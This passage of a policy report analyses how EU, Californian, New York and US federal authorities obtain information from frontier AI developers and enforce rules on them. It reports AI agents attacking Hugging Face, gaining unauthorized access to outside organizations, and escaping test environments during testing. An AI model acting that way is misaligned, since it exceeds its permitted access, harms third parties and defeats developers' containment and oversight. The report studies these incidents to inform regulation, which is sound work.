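Others can prompt the Commission to act. A national authority can ask it to use its powers, and a company that builds on a model can file a complaint. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in 2026, can issue an alert about a model if a majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Members of the public can complain to a national authority, but it is unclear whether they can complain about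 a general-purpose model.

### Access to the model itself

If a provider's documents do not show whether it has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how these evaluations work.

The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for access to the weights, the source code, and the computers that host the model, and for the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Officials can have as much access as the provider's own employees if the evaluation requires it.

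The power to demand deeper access to a model matters most when the model is closed. If a provider claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, officials could use the ordinary chat service to check whether it refuses, but they would need deeper access to test what a thief could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what officials do. Otherwise, the provider could learn which questions the officials asked and train the model to handle them.

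The evaluators can be the Commission's own staff or outside experts. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the best-qualified candidates, such as Apollo Research, which has an agreement with OpenAI. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

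None of the three state laws gives officials an express right to test a model.

### Orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to take measures to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

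The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the case is urgent and involves a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears on first examination to show a violation.

Formal proceedings can end in a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules for general-purpose models, failed to answer an information request properly, disobeyed an order under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

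For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

For a company with €200 million in turnover, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

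The Commission generally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts the period. If a violation ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission requested documents on 1 September 2028, it would have until 1 September 2033. Further requests could extend the deadline, but normally not beyond 1 March 2037, ten years after the violation ended. Time a case spends before the Court of Justice does not count.

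### Older models and signatories of the Code

Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises companies to work out which deadline applies to each model and document their reasons.

The later deadline matters less for frontier models, because few of them stay current that long. But the Commission counts everything developed from one large training run as a single model, so a provider might argue that a 2026 update to an older model also has until 2027 to comply.

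The Commission has said that when the AI Office checks companies that have signed the Code of Practice, it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and that these companies will benefit from "increased trust". A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice is not legally presumed to comply, and signing gives the AI Office more evidence to use against it if it doesn't. Signatories must send in their Model Reports without being asked, so officials can compare what a company promised with what it reported. Trust in signatories will be justified only if officials make that comparison.

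### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing.

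The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some providers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them.

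In October, news emerged that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

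Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

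### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act has exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". According to Recital 97, which *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that later puts such a model on the market must comply with the Act.

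The recital fits these cases better than the article, because a company that tests a future product is not doing so only for science.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test environment as the company putting the agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

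The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it is not a strong legal argument. Under the Act, a provider's obligations depend on what it did with the model, including whether it placed the model on the market. A company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone, even if the consequences reach Europe.

The Commission has a better argument based on the companies' other duties. Both companies sell systemic-risk models in the EU and must assess and reduce those models' risks. If an escaped model came from the same training run as one on the market, the AI Office could ask whether the company's assessment had covered the development stage. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that the Act may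 cover models that a company never releases.

The timing could also be a problem, because the incidents happened before the Commission's powers began, and the procedural regulation does not address whether the Commission can fine a company for earlier conduct. This problem would not arise for a failure that continued into August.

The answer will also affect other companies. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If Scannell is right, the AI Office has little control over dangerous testing before release. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, as the official's position implies, the Commission can punish poor containment but cannot make a company show beforehand that its containment works.

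### Penalties under the state laws

In California, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original version of the act would have set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

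These amounts are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every half hour, and its maximum fine in the EU would be several hundred million dollars.

If a court counted each failure separately, a large developer that failed to send four quarterly summaries of internal-use risk might owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. New York's maximum would be $1 million for the first failure and $3 million for each of the other three. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may still worry the company more than the fines.

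SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties under the law. If a smaller developer hid a critical safety incident, the Attorney General might be able to use California's unfair-competition law instead, which covers business practices that violate other statutes.

### New York's supervisory office

New York is the only one of the three states to create a dedicated office for frontier AI. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade.

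A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the statement's contents, including the company's names and addresses, certain owners, and people officials can contact. The developer must renew the statement every two years and after a change of ownership or other material change. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed.

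Officials can use these filings to learn who controls the company and whom to call after an incident, but not to assess a model's risks. The filing requirement also makes some violations easy to prove. The office can penalize a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information, which adds up to $365,000 over a year.

Large developers must also pay a share of the office's operating expenses, so the state can hire specialists without relying entirely on general taxes. A developer must keep paying even if it dislikes the office's conclusions, whereas it could replace an auditor it disagreed with.

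The office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, for example to explain what counts as losing control of a model. But it would probably need new legislation to require reports of escapes that hurt nobody, because the act counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury.

The choice of department may matter as much as its formal powers. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told the Cybersecurity Law Report that DFS was "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expected it to act more like a banking supervisor and to enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously, but was less sure how it would handle unclear standards, such as which incidents a company must report.

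### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 after a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. By then OpenAI also faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

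Bonta's complaint relies on two older bodies of California law. Unfair-competition law prohibits deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. A public nuisance is, broadly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or other rights of the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

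California is suing OpenAI and wants the court to order the company to change its practices, give up any profits from practices the state considers risky, and pay civil penalties (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out. In its defence, it also notes that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

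The objection is weak as a legal defence because competitors' failures do not excuse a company, but it might help OpenAI argue that its safeguards were reasonable by the standards of the time. OpenAI's work since the attack matters more to what the court should order than to whether the company broke the law, because a judge may see less need to impose necessary changes if the company has already made them. Bonta replies in the complaint that the extent of the violations and of future risk is still unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

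The nuisance claim could be difficult to prove because the attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries. Bonta will have to persuade the court that the danger to the public was serious even though the known harm was limited. The deception claim is more conventional, since the court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did.

### What the older laws offer that SB 53 does not

Bonta's use of older laws does not prove that OpenAI complied with SB 53, which he is also responsible for enforcing. The company's alleged failure to follow its internal policies might violate the act if those policies were part of its published framework.

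The older laws have practical advantages, though. The state had already concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so a case about a missing incident report would have been hard to win. A case about the framework would have depended on OpenAI's own wording and risked a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if Bonta had won, the penalty under SB 53 would have been at most $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models.

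SB 53 may still help in such cases because it requires companies to publish specific claims about how they manage catastrophic risk, which an attorney general can compare with internal documents. But lawsuits under the older laws usually follow a visible failure, so a company that quietly skipped a promised test might never receive a subpoena. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, made national news.

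A legal nonprofit has brought a separate case alleging that the attack violated California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

Governor Newsom responded to the incidents in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An executive order cannot raise SB 53's penalties or widen the act's definition of an incident. Those changes require legislation such as AB 1.

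### Who will do the work

The AI Office has broad powers but a small staff. Before its enforcement powers began, it had 140 staff members, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's drafters had called for 100 safety staff.

If ten companies each released a systemic-risk model every three months, the office would receive 40 new Model Reports a year, one for each member of its safety staff. Each report might contain hundreds of pages of test results. The same staff would also have to read updates, frameworks and incident reports, and any in-depth evaluation of a model could take several of them weeks.

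The Scientific Panel adds expertise but not full-time staff. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most members work in academia and serve renewable two-year terms. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. Its experts warned that security at leading laboratories was inadequate, which raised concern that many incidents go unreported. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

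Political pressure could limit enforcement too. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, according to The Next Web. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar response, so the Commission has a reason to prefer binding commitments to fines.

Comparable staffing and budget figures for Cal OES and New York's office are not readily available. California's arrangement would be awkward even if Cal OES were well staffed, because it receives the reports while the Attorney General decides whether to sue. Cal OES is an emergency-management agency, so it needs people who can recognize a worrying test result as well as people who can respond to a disaster. New York's office will both make rules and receive reports, and it can rely on developers' fees for funding.

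## Disclosure to the US federal government

As of December 2026, no federal statute or executive order imposes a general duty on frontier developers to tell the US government about their models. The government employs many of the people best able to interpret a worrying test result, including specialists in weapons and hacking, but officials rely on what companies volunteer and on powers Congress created for other purposes.

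### The reporting rule revoked in 2025

A general reporting duty existed for a time under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The October 2023 order directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the three states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

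Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Because companies had to report planned training, officials could learn about a model before it existed. SB 53 does not require companies to give California this advance notice.

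The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from companies about the industries that national defense depends on. Requiring software companies to keep filing safety reports was an unusual use of that power, and a court might have rejected it. Commerce proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could do so without Congress because the reporting requirement came from an executive order.

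### Voluntary testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal testing body. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

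Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. But it has no statutory power to delay or block a release or to disclose its findings, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website. Businesses that buy access to the models do not receive the findings. The public has occasionally seen results. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its British counterpart published their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

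Trump added a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. It works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
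3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Officials could receive a model up to 30 days before its developer gives it to selected companies. If the developer planned to do that on 1 March 2027, officials could have the model as early as 30 January, or only a day or two before the companies. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

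The order also covers less than the state laws do. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could greatly help someone make a pathogen. The order provides for access to models, but not to the company's own test results or incident records. Officials can learn a lot by testing a model, but testing won't reveal whether an earlier version escaped from the company's test environment.

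The administration completed the detailed framework in August but chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details, leaving even US allies to guess how it works. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

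Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because it stops developers from training for them, but it doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The government could disclose which companies take part, what they hand over and how it chooses the trusted partners without revealing the questions.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary "in form". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed how much pressure it could apply by other means.

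On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after weeks of negotiation. According to GovCon Wire, Anthropic then promised officials more access to its models and safeguards before release, and fast notice of significant jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

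OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month. Both companies had just seen a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks, so their cooperation was probably not voluntary.

When the government imposed the controls, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an interest in criticizing the controls, but its point is sound. Officials negotiated promises of information in private, so neither Congress nor the public can tell whether they asked for the right things. Companies also cannot know in advance how much they must disclose to avoid the same controls.

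### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. They promised stronger internal controls, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review the results. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

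The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December they are to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the first board review.

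These audits could start a year before the ones Illinois requires, but the companies have promised much less. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dated commitments do not include publishing an audit report or giving one to the government. The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce.

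### Contracts, securities filings and subpoenas

The government can also ask for information as a customer. A December 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget directs agencies that buy large language models to obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, and guidance for users. The memorandum implements an order against ideological bias in AI, so the information it covers reveals little about catastrophic risks. A developer that sells nothing to the government has no such obligations.

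Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and acknowledged that its models' autonomy could increase the harm from errors and misalignment. Companies often include such warnings in prospectuses but seldom say how likely the risks are.

A filing can also disclose new information. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. It had been less forthcoming about the acceleration in its public risk report in August.

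Securities law gives companies a strong reason to be accurate, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. A listed company must also generally report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule could cover an expensive theft of model weights that SB 53 misses because nobody was hurt. However, the rule concerns the company's own systems and data, so an agent's attack on another business might not count. A danger to the public also may not matter to investors if the company would not bear the cost.

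The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to provide information even if the company has not sold shares. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. According to CBS News, the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

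The FTC can investigate whether a company's practices were unfair or deceptive. This authority lets it compare public safety claims with internal records, as California is doing in its own case, but does not require companies to report regularly. Federal law also exempts material the FTC obtains by subpoena from public-records requests, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or settles.

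FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He is therefore negotiating voluntary commitments with companies that his agency is investigating. This may give him some leverage over them, but could also make it awkward to bring a case against a company whose cooperation the White House wants.

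### How a federal reporting rule could count in California

SB 53 allows for the possibility that the federal government will eventually require incident reports. Cal OES can designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

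A developer that wants to use the alternative must tell Cal OES. From then on, following the federal standard counts as compliance in California, and failing to follow it violates SB 53. Guidance documents also qualify, so if a federal agency issued good but voluntary guidance on reporting incidents, California could designate it, and any developer that opted in would be legally bound by it.

No current federal program looks suitable to replace California's incident reports. The June framework covers access to models, not incident reports, and Cal OES could hardly adopt a secret document as a public standard. Even if a suitable federal rule replaced the incident reports, developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports and send California their summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

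### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them. A December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats the June order as building on this one.

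A president can direct federal lawyers and influence how agencies award grants, but cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying it. Congress can override state law, and so can a federal agency using powers Congress gave it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, probably lacks such powers over AI models.

The task force would therefore need to persuade judges. It could argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

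Since the order, the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). A ruling against Colorado could encourage challenges to other AI laws, but rules about biased decisions raise different questions from a duty to publish safety information. xAI's separate case against California's training-data law is probably a closer guide to how SB 53 would fare in court, because it concerns compulsory disclosure.

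### One national rule or several state rules

Congress could settle the dispute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. In return, it would bar for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

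DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this bar could reach the three state laws on frontier developers. A state might reply that requiring a report at release regulates disclosure, not development. That argument would be harder to make for the duty to report risks from internal use. If the bar took effect in January 2027, it would last until January 2030 and could block the first two years of Illinois's audits.

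Supporters of a single national rule want to spare companies from having to meet different requirements in each state. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a later bill made this case for uniform standards on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A national agency could also compare incidents from every developer and consult classified intelligence. Voters outside California have no say in a California law, though it may determine how a company operates everywhere.

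Opponents object to replacing existing state laws with federal duties that may be weaker. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework proposed by then, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Three years is also a long time for preemption to last in this field. If it had begun three years before the Hugging Face attack, states could not have responded to anything learned in between.

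The argument about the cost of disclosure is fairly weak so far, because the three state laws are similar enough that a company can reuse most of its work. The cost would grow if states diverged, as California would by adopting AB 1's different definition of a large developer. But Congress could set a national minimum, let states add to it, and have one federal office receive incident reports for all the states. SB 53's rule on equivalent federal standards already offers a way to avoid duplicate reports without overriding state law.

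### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Sponsors of federal bills have moved towards a national minimum. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed from part of their draft (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties varying by developer size. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that the act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, while generally leaving states to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

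Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
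| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce the government's dependence on what developers choose to reveal. Its evaluators would see the model and the company's work directly, and they would test the model before the company used it internally, whereas the state laws require no public report until release. Under the other two proposals, the government would depend on outside organizations to find problems and describe them accurately, so the rules on who chooses and pays those organizations would matter a great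 deal.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would give companies a reason to answer officials' questions quickly and fully, because an incomplete answer could delay approval of their products. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model whether or not anyone has read its report. Under the MONITOR Act, though, a small or slow regulator could also delay safe models. Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which would at least give companies published rules.

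The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. To enforce the limits on growth, officials would need reliable measurements of capability growth, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. The bill could lead to disclosures that no current American law requires.

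None of the three is close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, including one that would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on advanced AI developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump still opposed federal legislation in September and could veto a bill.

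The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, eight months after the first Illinois audit duties.

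## What regulators learn about biological and chemical risks

When California's legislature passed SB 53, it listed biological attacks among the risks that concerned it. A public health authority would want to know how much a frontier model helps a novice or an expert cause harm, whether its safeguards hold against attempts to get around them, who has already tried to misuse it, and how quickly a warning would arrive. The table compares the main disclosure duties with these needs.

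| Duty | Help to novices and experts | Strength of safeguards | Attempted misuse | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (states) | Thresholds, but no results | Planned safeguards | No | Reviewed yearly |
| Transparency report (states) | Summary of results | Summary of steps taken | No | By release |
| Internal-use summary (states) | For internal use only | For internal use only | No | Every three months by default |
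| Incident report (states) | No | Only if harm followed | Only if harm followed | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Compliance audit (Illinois) | No | Whether the company kept its promises | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Full results, with human comparisons | Safeguards and their limitations | No specific entry | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
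| Model Report update (EU Code) | New results | New weaknesses | Near misses | A "reasonable" time, then five business days |
| Serious incident report (EU Code) | The outputs that contributed to the harm | Safeguards that failed | Only if harm followed | 10 days for a death; 15 for serious injury |

The largest gap in what regulators learn concerns attempted misuse. Requests to a closed model go through a service the developer controls, so the developer may be the only organization able to notice a customer working towards a weapon. The EU's Code suggests that signatories track violations of their usage rules, but neither the Code nor any of the state laws requires developers to report such violations to officials regularly.

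### What the definitions leave out

SB 53 covers help with a chemical or biological weapon only if the model provides "expert-level assistance" and the foreseeable harm exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law does not define that term. On the five-point scale that Anthropic gives its expert testers, a 2 means the model provides specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it provides guidance comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A company could argue that a model scoring 2 falls outside the law, even if that help would be enough for someone with some training.

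The casualty threshold is a bigger problem for incident reports than for risk assessments. A developer assessing a contagious pathogen can easily foresee more than 50 victims. But once an outbreak has started, health officials need to know about the first few patients while they can still contain it.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion is reasonable for textbook facts but harder to apply when a model gathers scattered facts, adapts them to one person's situation and explains what went wrong. A developer could argue that every fact the model gave was already public. The better reading is that tailored advice is not available elsewhere in a similar form, but no court has decided the point.

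The EU's Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk among four risks that a signatory must assess for every covered model. It has no casualty threshold and no exception for public information. SB 53 refers only to weapons, but the Code covers accidents as well as attacks, so a model that led a well-meaning researcher into a dangerous mistake could be relevant too.

The Code also requires evaluators to try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and it suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

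### Biological tests in recent system cards

Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains one of the more detailed public accounts of biological and chemical testing. The card uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

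| Test | Comparison | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions that include images | Experts averaged 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Two long virology tasks | Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Success for all 10 pathogens by at least one method would count as "low concern" | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | 57 human participants | Above the 75th percentile on both measures |
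| Biology experts' ratings of its help | Scale of 0 to 4 | Median of 2 |
| Chemistry experts' ratings of its help | Same scale | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert; a third gave it 0 |

Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It judged the remaining catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible". It concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Even so, Anthropic restricted access to some of the model's biology research abilities.

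Test scores alone would not have led to this decision. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, yet the biology experts who worked with it rated its help as only moderate. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the decision depends on human-intensive evaluations. That is a weakness when the panel is small and one chemist finds the model useless while two others compare it to an expert. But relying on the automated tests would be worse. Anthropic doubts that results on the DNA-screening test show whether a design would work, and plans to stop reporting them.

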